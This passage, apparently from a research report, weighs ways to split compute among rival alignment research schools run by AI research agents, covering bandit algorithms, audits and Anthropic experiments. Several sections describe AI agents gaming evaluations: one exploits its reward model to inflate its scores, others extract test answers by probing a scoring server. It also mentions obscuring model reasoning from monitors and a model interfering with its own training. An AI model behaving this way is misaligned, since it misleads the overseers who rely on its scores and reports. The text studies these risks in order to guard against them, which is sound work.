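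The opposite failure is to keep funding a school after the reason for its share has gone. Schweiger and colleagues observe that people who have built careers on fruitless ideas go on defending them, and a guaranteed share gives those people an income. The signs build up slowly. The school repeats the previous term's predictions with later dates in its renewal requests, its younger members move to other agendas, and its raters approve nearly everything its agents propose. By then the school may also hold the same assumptions as A, so that its share no longer protects against anything. If the share ends by default, the school has to make a fresh case for keeping it. To stop A's members from voting it down, the laboratory can leave the decision to people from neither school, who check the case against the conditions written down at the start.

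### Unused compute and bargains between schools

School C may be unable to use its 10 units, because agent foundations needs people to think about definitions and more agents may not help. If C loses unused units at the end of each quarter, it will run pointless experiments to avoid losing them. The laboratory could let C save units for up to a year. This would also help any school whose smallest useful experiment takes more than one quarter's share. The laboratory could also let C exchange units for money. At $22,000 a unit and $150 an hour, one unit would pay for about 147 hours of a researcher's time, which may be worth far more to C than 1,000 AAR-hours. Anything left after a year should return to the common pool.

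Schools can also bargain with one another by lending parts of their shares. Loans help when schools' best projects come at different times or when an experiment is too large for one quarter's share. If C needs 30 units at once and receives 10 a quarter, it can borrow 20 from A and return them from its next two shares. But C's share might end before it has returned them all, so the laboratory should not allow loans that run past the end of the term.

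B and C could also pool their shares for a joint project that is neither's first choice. If each values a unit spent on the joint project at 70% of a unit spent on its own favourite, the 20 pooled units are worth 14 to each, compared with the 10 each would otherwise have. With equal shares and steady returns, both gain whenever each values the joint project more than half as much as its favourite. Schools as far apart as control and agent foundations may find few such projects.

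Another kind of bargain limits the harm one agenda does to another. Suppose A plans to train a model so that its written reasoning looks harmless, and B's safeguards work by reading that reasoning. B could offer A 3 units to use a different training method. Both benefit if the change sets A back by less than 3 units' worth of progress and saves B more than 3 units' worth.

Schools that disagree about the facts can bet compute on them. Suppose school A thinks there is a 20% chance that a planned experiment will show models deceiving people without practice, and school B thinks there is a 60% chance. If A bets 5 units against this result and B bets 5 units on it, A expects to gain 3 units and B expects to gain 1, so both will accept the bet even though they can't both be right.

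A bet can make sense even if A and B agree on the odds. Suppose both think there is a 50% chance that models deceive without practice. If models do, a unit of compute is worth 3 points to B and 1 to A, and if they don't, the values are reversed. If A gives B 5 units in the first case and B gives A 5 units in the second, each school gains an average of 5 points by its own measure, because the compute goes to whichever school can do more with it.

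Someone has to enforce all these bargains. A school that loses a bet may sincerely believe that its next experiment is too urgent to give up the compute it owes. Since the laboratory controls the compute, it can transfer the units itself. It should also limit what a small school can give away. If C could trade all its future shares to A for one large grant now, A could remove its only critic on some question, and the laboratory would lose the protection that the reserve was meant to provide. C should be free to lend or stake units above its smallest useful share, but not its place in the reserve.

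## Moving compute between schools as results arrive

A laboratory that reviews its budget every quarter can move compute towards schools that are making progress. But a school with little compute produces few results, so the laboratory may never discover that it cut the wrong one. Manski's adaptive version of minimax regret addresses this when new results narrow each school's bounds. Bandit methods don't require bounds, but they do require a score for each option tried.

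The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines and can find out how well each one pays only by playing it. Each coin goes either to the machine that has paid best so far or to one that might be better. In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) judge a method by its regret, which here means the gap between what the gambler won and what the best single machine would have paid over the same rounds.

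### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling dates from 1933 and was designed for clinical trials. For schools, it would work like this:

1. For each school, keep a probability distribution over the success rate of its projects.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
3. Fund a project from the school with the highest draw.
4. Update that school's distribution with the result, and repeat.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, the second in 400 of 1,000 and the third in 2 of 5. A rule that always picks the option with the best average would choose the first every time and learn nothing more about the third. Thompson sampling picks each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best, so it picks the first 82% of the time, the third 18% and the second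 almost never.

In the earlier track records, school A had succeeded in 10 of 50 projects and school C in none of 5. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, C still has a 26% chance of being the better school and would get about that share of new projects. After five more failures, its share would drop to 9%.

If success rates are fixed, the method's regret grows about as slowly in the long run as any method's can. But an agenda's success rate changes as its tools and the models it studies change. Russo and colleagues suggest gradually giving old results less weight. If each result loses 10% of its remaining weight per quarter, a two-year-old result counts 43% as much as a new one. They also warn that the method explores too much when time is short. When there are fewer tries left than options, sticking with the best option tried so far is better.

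A more serious problem for alignment is that Thompson sampling never picks an option that cannot be the best, even if trying it would reveal which option is best. An experiment on whether models learn to deceive without practice might solve nothing by itself, but it could settle whether A or B should get the compute. The laboratory should set aside separate compute for such experiments.

### Successive halving

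Successive halving is designed to pick one winner. Suppose school A has eight ideas and 24 units of compute. It spends 8 units in each of three rounds and drops the worse half of the ideas after each round. All eight ideas get 1 unit each, the best four get 2 more each, and the best two get another 4 each. The winner gets 7 units in total, compared with 3 if A had divided the compute equally. A also needs only 14 evaluations, which helps if each one takes an expert's time.

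Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, prove that the method finds the best option if every option's score eventually settles and the budget is large enough. The budget needed depends on how quickly the scores settle and how close the final scores are. If we don't know how quickly they settle, we can't rule out that a discarded option would have won. In their experiments choosing settings for training models, the method typically reached comparable accuracy about ten times faster than the usual approaches.

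This works well for ideas within a school, where one reward model can score them all, but poorly for whole schools, because it would permanently drop an agenda that starts slowly.

### Multiplicative weights

Exp3 makes fewer assumptions. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), payoffs may drift over time, or an adversary may even choose them. Exp3 starts by giving every option the same weight. In each round, it picks an option at random in proportion to the weights, observes its payoff, and multiplies its weight by an exponential of that payoff.

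Exp3 receives only the score of the option it picked, so it first divides that score by the probability of picking the option. If an option has a 10% chance of being picked and scores 0.3, it counts as 3 when picked and as 0 otherwise, which averages out to 0.3. A laboratory that funds every school sees every school's score, so it can skip this correction. Without the correction, Exp3 reduces to the multiplicative weights rule, also known as Hedge, which *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) identifies as the core of Exp3.

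With K options, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that Exp3's average regret is at most

√(2 × n × K × ln K)

For three schools and twelve quarterly reviews, the limit on regret is 8.9, which is not very reassuring when the worst possible regret is 12. Seeing only the chosen option's score raises the limit by a factor of √K, according to *Online Learning* (2019), so a laboratory that sees all three scores can lower it to about 5.1. With all three scores visible, the limit over 1,000 rounds would be 47, or less than 5% of the maximum. The guarantee is therefore much more useful to agents choosing hundreds of small experiments than to someone who revises a budget four times a year. It also measures regret only against backing one school throughout, and a fixed split might have done better than that.

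Bandit algorithms have had some success at dividing research compute. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 512 calls to solve a geometry problem and divided the calls among ten parallel attempts. Thompson sampling beat taking turns in six of eight combinations of model and problem, tied in one and lost in one. None of the gaps was much larger than its standard error, though, and a program scored every attempt exactly. Xing and colleagues also have no proof that the usual guarantees apply, because an attempt changes as it receives more calls, just as a school changes as it receives more compute.

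### One round of updating

Suppose the weights start at 60 for school A, 25 for B and 15 for C, and each school keeps a reserve of 10 units of compute. The laboratory divides the other 70 units in proportion to the weights. After a quarter, the schools' progress scores are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 on a common scale, though such a scale is hard to construct. The laboratory then multiplies each weight by exp(0.5 × score).

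| School | Old weight | Score | Multiplier | New weight | Share of the 70 units | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.2 | 1.105 | 66.3 | 57.3% | 50.1 |
| B | 25 | 0.6 | 1.350 | 33.7 | 29.1% | 30.4 |
| C | 15 | 0.1 | 1.051 | 15.8 | 13.6% | 19.5 |

The new split is about 50/30/20. Most of the change from 60/25/15 comes from the reserve, which alone would have produced 52/27.5/20.5. The quarter's results moved only about 3 units to B, 2 of them from A and 1 from C. One good quarter is weak evidence, so the shift should be small.

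The 0.5 is the learning rate, which sets how strongly each round's scores affect the split. It should be smaller with more rounds. The laboratory has to carry forward the weights, not the final units. If it used 50/30/20 as the next weights, it would apply the reserve again every quarter, and the schools would drift towards equal shares even if their scores were identical.

The original version of Exp3 has a similar floor because it mixes a small share of an equal split into its probabilities, though it does this to keep its estimates stable, not to protect minorities. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that this share can't exceed roughly 1/√n without increasing regret. That limit is 29% for twelve rounds, close to the 30% reserved here, but only 10% for a hundred rounds. By this measure, the reserve would add little regret over three years of quarterly reviews, but much more if the laboratory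 updated the split every week.

### What happens when agents exploit a reward model

Now suppose C's agents learn to exploit C's reward model, which starts giving them 1.5 every round. The true value of their work is still 0.1, and A and B still earn 0.2 and 0.6.

| Rounds | C's share of the 70 units | Total units for A/B/C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 52.0/27.5/20.5 |
| 1 | 24% | 45.2/27.9/26.9 |
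| 2 | 36% | 37.6/27.1/35.3 |
| 3 | 50% | 29.9/25.1/45.0 |
| 6 | 84% | 14.8/16.6/68.7 |

After three rounds, C holds half of the unreserved compute. After six, the average reported score per unit has doubled from 0.58 to 1.16, while true progress per unit has fallen from 0.29 to 0.20. A budget holder who sees only the reported scores would conclude that the laboratory is doing better than before.

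A score of 1.5 breaks the rule that payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, but capping it at 1 would only delay the problem. C would pass half of the compute in six rounds instead of three. The regret guarantee would apply again, but only to the reported scores, by which C is the best school. It would not cover the true payoffs, for which those scores are a flawed proxy. More compute may also help C's agents find further flaws, so each increase in compute could lead to another.

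No method that uses only the same scores can solve this problem. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves this by constructing two situations in which each option produces the same pattern of proxy scores but the best option differs, so the scores alone cannot identify it. In a simulation where the proxy overrated some options more than others, choosing by proxy score alone never found the best option.

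### Audits, caps and fresh ratings

The most useful safeguard is to have people outside the school check a random sample of its projects before its share goes up. Suppose C reports ten projects, all with a model score of 1.5, and each has a 20% chance of an audit. For every audited project, the laboratory replaces the model's score with

model's score + (auditor's score − model's score) / probability of an audit

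Unaudited projects keep their model scores. If auditors check two projects and give each 0.1, those two count as −5.5 each, and the average over all ten is 0.1, the true value. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (2026) feeds scores corrected like this into exponential weights. The correction is right only on average across repeated random audits. If auditors happen to check one project or three instead of two, the average over the ten projects is 0.8 or −0.6, so small schools need a higher audit rate.

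Audits are cheap compared with the compute they protect. Two eight-hour audits at $150 an hour cost $2,400, or about a tenth of a unit. The laboratory can save more by auditing high-scoring projects more often, as long as every project has some chance of being audited and the formula uses the actual audit probabilities. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, varying the audit rate in this way cost about 10% less than a constant rate and was just as accurate.

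Auditors can be wrong too, and the correction then steers the laboratory towards their mistakes. For work with a measurable outcome, a test that the agents have never seen is better. Limiting how often agents can submit work for scoring is a poor substitute. Wen and colleagues found that some agents worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Limits stopped this only when they allowed about ten submissions in hundreds of hours, and under looser limits the agents used their submissions more carefully.

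Capping how much a school's share can rise per round limits the damage while an audit is under way. With a cap of 3 units, C would have 29.5 units after three rounds of exploitation instead of 45. It would not have affected the ordinary round above, in which B gained 2.9 units. The cap would also slow the growth of a school that makes a real breakthrough, so the laboratory could lift it for a result that outsiders have reproduced.

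C's own members should also repeat their blind ratings every quarter, on new work, so that the laboratory can update the reward model. These ratings can't show whether the raters are right, so the audits have to come from outside.

### Slow results and the review interval

School C may work on a theorem for two years without a result. If the laboratory scores each of those quarters as zero while A and B keep earning 0.2 and 0.6, C's share of the 70 units falls from 15% to 3.5% in eight quarters. Its reserve brings its total to 12.5 units. If the theorem turns out to be worth 0.6 for each of the eight quarters, C should have had about 30 units by that point. Scoring the theorem only in the quarter when it appears would recover little of the shortfall.

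A pending result is better treated as missing than scored as zero. While C's result is pending, the laboratory can hold C's part of the 70 units constant and let A and B compete for the rest. When the result arrives, the laboratory credits it to every quarter C spent on it. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) describes a related approach that skips rounds whose feedback comes extremely late. Each project also needs a due date, after which a missing result counts as zero, so that a school can't protect its share by leaving results pending indefinitely.

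*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) reports that late feedback adds a fixed amount to regret if payoffs are random, but multiplies regret if an adversary can set them. For Exp3, the upper bound on regret grows with the square root of the delay, so it doubles when results take four rounds instead of one. With only twelve quarterly rounds, that bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee, so the case for funding slow schools has to rest on the reserve and on estimates of their prospects.

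Reviewing more often gives the laboratory more chances to move compute but less evidence each time. Suppose B succeeds in 20% of its projects and C in 10%, and each project takes 0.8 units of compute. If B gets about 30 units a quarter and C about 20, B runs 37 projects and C runs 25. The standard error of the difference between their success rates is then about 9 percentage points, nearly as large as the true difference. After a year it is about 4.5 points. With monthly reviews, the laboratory would have even less evidence than it does each quarter and would mostly be moving compute in response to luck.

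The learning rate has to match the interval between reviews. If the laboratory switched from quarterly to weekly reviews but kept the rate at 0.5 and the same scoring scale, C would have half of the unreserved compute in three weeks because its reward model is being exploited.

Quarterly reviews on fixed dates are a reasonable default for the three schools. A fixed date prevents a school from asking for a review just after a lucky result, and it is simpler than detecting when progress has stalled. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, chose fixed reviews for single research agents because they considered plateau detection "fragile". Agents within a school can get feedback far more often. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) found that testing each candidate program on a random part of the test set kept search almost as effective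 as using all of it, but that choosing which candidates to keep required comparable scores. The same division would work here, with quick partial checks during the quarter and a full evaluation before any compute moves between schools.

The amount of exploration can also depend on how much of the budget is left. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeScientist*, built a research agent that chooses between directions with probability proportional to

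value^(1 / fraction of budget left)

with the exponent capped at 10. If two directions have values of 0.6 and 0.3, the agent picks the better one 67% of the time at the start and 94% of the time when a quarter of the budget remains. On eight tasks this averaged 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always picking the best direction and 0.546 for picking at random, though with only one run per task. The logic applies to a school with a fixed grant. It applies less well to a laboratory whose budget is renewed every year, because what it learns late in one year is still useful in the next.

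### Scores and training logs

Every method so far judges an experiment only by its score. While developing their agents, Wen and colleagues tried an evolutionary search of this kind, which kept and modified ideas according to their scores. In their example, an idea scores badly because its gradients, which determine how a model changes during training, become far too large. The search might then abandon the whole direction. An agent that reads the training logs can see what went wrong, change the settings and run the experiment again, and may get a strong result from the same idea.

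One advantage of score-driven search is that it can be used to push agents towards neglected directions. Wen and colleagues still prefer agents that diagnose their own failures, partly because such agents improve as language models do. They say this pattern was consistent across many development runs, but they did not test it at full scale.

Other experiments also found that detailed feedback works better than overall scores. In *MoMHa* (2026), an agent improved the software around a language model that was classifying text. The model's accuracy reached 41.0% when the agent saw only scores and 57.0% when it saw full records of each attempt. Adding a written summary to the scores lowered accuracy to 34.9%, probably because the summary hid which step had failed. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) found that search was faster and produced better programs when the model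 saw how each component had performed, and not just an overall score. A quarterly report to the budget holder could also hide why a school is struggling, so whoever reviews the school should have its raw logs.

A run can be stuck even when its logs show no errors. When Cai and colleagues started eight identical agents on the same problem, their best scores levelled off at values from 68 to 100, and more compute did not close the gaps. Each agent mostly kept refining the kind of solution it had found early on. The researchers then restarted an agent as four copies that kept its files but not its conversation history, and continued with the best copy. At equal cost over 13 tasks, this method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for a single uninterrupted run. When a school's progress stalls, restarting it may therefore be better than cutting its budget.

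Before cutting a school's share because of a low score, the laboratory could have an agent from outside the school read the logs and judge whether the idea failed or only the experiment did. If only the experiment failed, the school gets one rerun, after writing down the fix and the expected result. A rerun takes 0.8 units, which is a small loss compared with abandoning a sound agenda. Without the limit of one rerun, a school could explain away every failure, since it can always change some setting.

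## Whether spreading research has beaten backing the favourite

The arguments for spreading compute have rested mainly on mathematical models with invented figures. Two experiments at Anthropic tested part of the idea on working agents by comparing teams whose AARs started in different directions with teams whose AARs did not. The team with different starting points did much better in the April 2026 experiment, but a larger study in August 2026 found no benefit.

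### Nine agents with nine directions

Wen and colleagues gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, scored by the performance gap recovered (PGR). The weak teacher model had half a billion parameters and the strong student had four billion. The student had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23.

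The team then ran nine agents, each with its own vague research direction, and another nine without assigned directions. The directed agents improved faster and reached 0.97 after five days. Anthropic says the undirected agents reached almost triple the human score, which puts them a little below 0.69.

Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The researchers then calculated the Shannon entropy of the ideas, which measures how evenly they cover the families. It is 0 bits if every idea belongs to one family and about 3.5 bits if all eleven are equally common. The undirected agents quickly settled on a few families, especially self-training, while the directed agents stayed spread out.

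Asking for many ideas did not have the same effect as assigning directions. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents working from it made much less progress. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded reasonable failed in practice. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

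The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Five of the methods that Wen and colleagues describe work on quite different principles, yet all had PGRs between 0.62 and 0.93. One looks inside the strong model for a pattern that tracks whether a statement is true, and another trains first on the examples the weak teacher is most confident about. A funder who backed only the directions the researchers favoured would have missed some methods that scored several times as high as the humans did.

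There was apparently only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the gap. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked to the scoring server, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts on one test set. That inflates the agents' lead over the human researchers more than the gap between the two teams, since both teams had the same access.

Not all the methods worked on other tasks. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. In the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers used a method that had scored 0.78 on chat and saw no clear improvement. This method corrects the weak teacher's labels with the strong model's preferences, which were too weak in the production data to help. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they tried only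 one simple way of asking.

That trial included only one method, so it cannot show whether a diverse team's methods transfer better. But if nobody can predict which method will transfer, a team that finishes with several different methods has more to try than one with twenty versions of the same method.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues measured variety in a similar way, with seven to ten families of methods for each alignment failure. During a run, variety stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising. How broadly the agents explored was unrelated to how well they did.

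Their agents mostly followed the published literature. For flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. But on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, the agents switched from ordinary supervised training to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it scored better.

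Convergence can be a sign that an idea is good. For deception, the best human proposal and the best AAR method both centred on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. But according to *Beneath the Diff* (2026), a study of automated research loops, the range of changes that agents try can also narrow because a few of them reliably raise the score, even when the underlying system has not improved.

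Chen and colleagues directly compared different starting points for teams of five agents working on jailbreaks. They ran three kinds of team seven times each. Some teams received no human ideas, some a single idea that all five agents shared, and some five different ideas, one per agent. The teams without human ideas finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error.

The five ideas made the agents' early work more varied. Entropy began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally popular families of methods, compared with 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families, for teams that shared an idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families.

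In a further test, the researchers enforced novelty throughout the run by letting an agent train a model only if a language model judge scored the agent's proposal above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The table compares the winning methods with and without this rule, on the benchmarks and in the Petri audit.

| Alignment failure | Surprise score, without and with the rule | Gap closed on benchmarks, without and with the rule | Petri result with the rule |
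|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 39, 64 | 23%, 34% | Worse |
| Power seeking | 42, 66 | 41%, 41% | Much better |

On flattery, the novel method gained 11 points on the benchmarks, but in the audit the resulting model was rated only slightly safer than the untrained one. On power seeking, the method gained nothing on the benchmarks but did far better in the audit. A budget holder who saw only the benchmark scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases.

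### Why the two studies might disagree

One likely reason is that Wen and colleagues' directed agents kept exploring different families, while Chen and colleagues' agents gave up their differences almost at once. The August instructions told agents to try the human idea first but let them abandon it for something better, and they could see what was scoring well on a shared leaderboard. The result is therefore evidence against giving agents different first ideas and then letting them converge. It provides little evidence about keeping them apart for the whole run, which a separate reward model for each school might do.

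The problems also differed in their starting points. Chen and colleagues' agents began with a survey of the literature, which already contains methods that work for failures such as flattery, while weak-to-strong supervision had no comparably good starting point. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks and found that greedy search, which keeps building on the best result so far, tended to do better when improvements were plentiful, and broader search when they were rare. This would explain both Anthropic results, although nobody has measured how common improvements were in either study.

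Evidence on variety in general is just as mixed. *FML-bench* (2025) reported that, among agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. The 2026 version of the benchmark found no significant link between the variety of an agent's solutions and its final score. The later study made a more controlled comparison by removing the agents' own code editors and other supporting tools, so it deserves more weight on the effect of search strategy alone.

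Chance is another possible explanation. When Chen and colleagues repeated some of their runs on flattery, results from identical set-ups differed by more than the gaps between different set-ups that they were trying to measure. Their jailbreak experiment had seven runs of each kind, so its finding is more reliable than one based on a single pair of teams, but it covers only one alignment failure and one small model.

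Chen and colleagues also report that their teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, and they call this exploratory phase the productive part. This is weak evidence that variety helps, because their measure of variety hardly fell afterwards and early gains are usually easier whatever the agents do.

Running several copies of an agent does not help much by itself. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, a single run averaged 0.47 and the best of several independent runs averaged about 0.54. Repeatedly restarting from the best copy, which let the agent build on the best result so far, averaged 0.78.

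In the running example, this suggests managing agents differently from school to school. Much has been published on School A's benchmarks, so its agents can probably be left to converge. If School C's problems have few known solutions, its agents should each have a distinct direction and keep it for longer.

### Shared benchmarks

Neither Anthropic study tested rival schools. In the April study, all the agents tried to raise the same metric, PGR, and in the August study, all the agents working on a given alignment failure tried to improve on the same set of benchmarks. The agents disagreed, in effect, about which method would raise a shared score, whereas rival schools disagree about whether raising that score is progress. The experiments are therefore closer to a test of how one school should divide its own compute.

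One experiment in the August study did use different measures. Chen and colleagues ran three teams of eight agents on jailbreaks and gave each team a different benchmark to improve. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. Almost none of this progress carried over when the researchers tested each team's winning method on three other benchmarks of the same kind, where the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

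These benchmarks all aim to measure resistance to harmful requests. If gains on one don't carry over to the others, gains on school A's measure seem even less likely to carry over to school C's. This supports funding several schools, because a laboratory that backs one measure could raise its score on that measure for years without improving what it cares about.

But the same study supports judging one team by several measures at once. When agents had to improve their scores on three to five benchmarks together, their methods did generalise to a benchmark they had never seen. Where schools A and B partly accept each other's tests, one joint project that must pass both may be worth more than two separate projects. Using the geometric mean of the two scores would keep the agents from ignoring either school's test.

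Most existing automated research systems would need substantial changes to compare schools. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) audited 21 such systems and found that 17 used a single number to decide which work to keep, rank or continue. Nineteen produced a score or report that other researchers had no established way to contest.

Settled disputes might provide a fairer test. Bowkis and colleagues suggest evaluating agents on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. A laboratory could take such a dispute, train reward models on each side's earlier judgments, and either give all the compute to one side's agents or split the same amount between both. It could then judge the two allocations against the eventual answer instead of one school's benchmark. A reliable result would require many such disputes, and settled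 disputes may be easier than the ones that divide alignment researchers now.

### Simulated scientists

Simulations can repeat the comparison thousands of times, but their results depend on how the programmer models research. Weisberg and Muldoon represented each possible research approach as a point on a landscape, whose height showed how significant the approach was. Their "followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried, and their "mavericks" avoided them. Weisberg and Muldoon found that mavericks made followers more productive, which became a well-known argument for diversity.

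Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, argue that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown that dividing the work benefits knowledge. They attribute the earlier conclusions to errors, so Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation should not count for much in a decision about compute.

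Diversity can still be useful. Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, modelled "explorers", who look for new approaches, and "extractors", who develop work that has already proved fruitful. Dividing the work between them helped unless scientists could move only to neighbouring approaches, as in Weisberg and Muldoon's model. An AAR can start its next experiment almost anywhere, so the case in which dividing the work helped may fit it better. In practice, though, agents may stay close to their early ideas, as Cai and colleagues' agents did.

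All these simulations give each approach one true height, and a scientist who reaches a peak knows that it is higher than the ground nearby. Kitcher's and Zollman's models likewise assume that everyone interprets results the same way. Rival alignment schools, each with its own reward model, would assign different heights to the same approach. A simulation of them would have to let scientists climb according to their own school's estimates and reveal the true heights much later, if at all.

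### Uranium and vaccines

Large parallel programmes have succeeded in the past. In 1942 the United States could not tell which way of making material for an atomic bomb would be ready first. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb, and separating it is difficult because the isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. The government pursued gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and centrifuges, along with reactors that make plutonium. It dropped the centrifuges late that year and added thermal diffusion in 1944.

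The Manhattan Project's gaseous diffusion plant cost about $512 million, the electromagnetic plant $478 million and the thermal diffusion plant $16 million. The plutonium works cost another $390 million, out of about $1.9 billion for the whole project. By 1945 engineers were running the three separation plants in sequence, each enriching the uranium further. A planner who chose one method in 1942 would never have discovered that the rivals could complement each other. But the programme also shows the limits of spreading, because it abandoned the centrifuge, which later became the standard way to enrich uranium.

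In 2020 the US government's Operation Warp Speed committed more than $10 billion to six Covid vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies.

| Technology | Candidate | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Pfizer–BioNTech | December 2020 |
| mRNA | Moderna | December 2020 |
| Viral vector | Johnson & Johnson | February 2021 |
| Viral vector | AstraZeneca | Never |
| Protein | Novavax | July 2022 |
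| Protein | Sanofi–GSK | Never |

Regulators had never licensed an mRNA vaccine before the pandemic. If the programme had backed only protein vaccines, which had the longest record and had been in use for decades, the first authorisation would have come 19 months later. Backing mRNA alone would have worked only with the right companies, since a third mRNA vaccine, from the German company CureVac, was only about 48% effective in its main trial.

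The two governments, one facing a war and the other a pandemic, spent more to run the alternatives at full scale at the same time instead of dividing a fixed budget. This fits the economists' finding that parallel work mainly saves time. Someone with 100 units of compute can give more to one school only by giving less to another, which is a harder choice. Both programmes could also measure success, since engineers could test how enriched the uranium was and vaccine makers ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Alignment has no equivalent test of whether a method will work on a much more capable model.

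The examples are also biased, because people remember programmes that succeeded. Researchers have tried several technologies for an HIV vaccine over four decades, but none has produced a licensed one. Concentrating on a favourite has had famous successes too. In 1962 NASA chose one of three main plans for reaching the Moon, and astronauts landed seven years later.

Suppose that 30 urgent programmes spread their money, 10 back a favourite, and each programme has a 20% chance of success. On average, six of the programmes that spread their money will succeed, and two of those that backed a favourite. Counting only successes would make spreading look three times as good, even though it made no difference. A fair comparison would use a list of programmes made before anyone knew the results, and compare those with similar budgets. The uranium and vaccine examples show that a less established option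 can win, but not how often it does.

### How many independent bets there are

Spreading protects a laboratory only if its schools can fail separately. A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly correlation weakens that protection. If N results vary equally and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as uncertain as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent results. This is the effective number of bets. Five schools at ρ = 0.5 count as 1.7.

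| Correlation between schools | 3 schools | 5 schools | 20 schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many schools a laboratory adds. When ρ is 0.5, that limit is 2. Reducing the correlation then helps far more than adding schools. Schools with opposing assumptions are especially valuable because their correlation may be negative. For example, two schools at ρ = −0.2 count as 2.5 bets.

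The formula describes the uncertainty of an average, so it does not directly give the chance that at least one school succeeds. Suppose each of five schools has a 20% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If half the time a common cause makes all five succeed or fail together, and otherwise they are independent, the correlation is 0.5 and that chance falls to 44%.

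Nobody has measured ρ for alignment schools, but several studies have measured it for AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 questions. With the same error rates but independent errors, the expected number would have been less than one. If schools A, B and C all use the same language model and agree that a result is sound, their agreement may be much weaker evidence than it appears.

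The correlation between schools could be lower than the correlation between judges in these studies, because research involves more steps than judging an answer and experiments can correct some mistakes. It could also be higher, because the judges were at least separate models or configurations, and the schools' agents may not be. A laboratory could roughly estimate it by giving every school's agents the same problems with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistakes.

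### Why automated research may fail together

Bowkis and colleagues mainly examine how a developer decides that its next AI model is safe. The developer has to combine many research results into an estimate of the probability that the model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. That estimate can be wrong because reviewers miss errors in individual results. Even if every result is correct within its stated uncertainty, the estimate can still be wrong if the developer treats results as independent when they are not.

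They identify three sources of correlation. AI agents may share weights, training data and training methods. Human reviewers may share biases. And different pieces of research may share assumptions, methods and concepts, like the ten encouraging results that all rested on one assumption.

Funding several schools mainly addresses the third source, because the schools start from different assumptions. Using different raters for each reward model helps with the second. Neither changes the language model that does the work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some reason to think that the model matters even when its topic changes. Its agents covered the research directions that human scientists pursued in 2026 papers, but their proposals matched almost none of the human approaches or research plans. A topic may have many good approaches, so a mismatch is not necessarily a fault. Still, a model assigned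 to C's agenda may not pursue it as C's members would.

Bowkis and colleagues add that correlations can change suddenly. For example, if many papers rely on the assumption that a model cannot interfere with its own training, and a later model learns to do so, all those papers could become unreliable at once. Measuring the correlation on today's models would not have revealed this risk.

They also note that results can depend on one another as a group even when no two are correlated. Suppose schools A and B each have a 50% chance of success, and school C succeeds only when exactly one of them does. No pair is correlated, so the formula treats them as three independent schools. Yet all three fail 25% of the time, twice as often as if they were independent.

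### Using different base models

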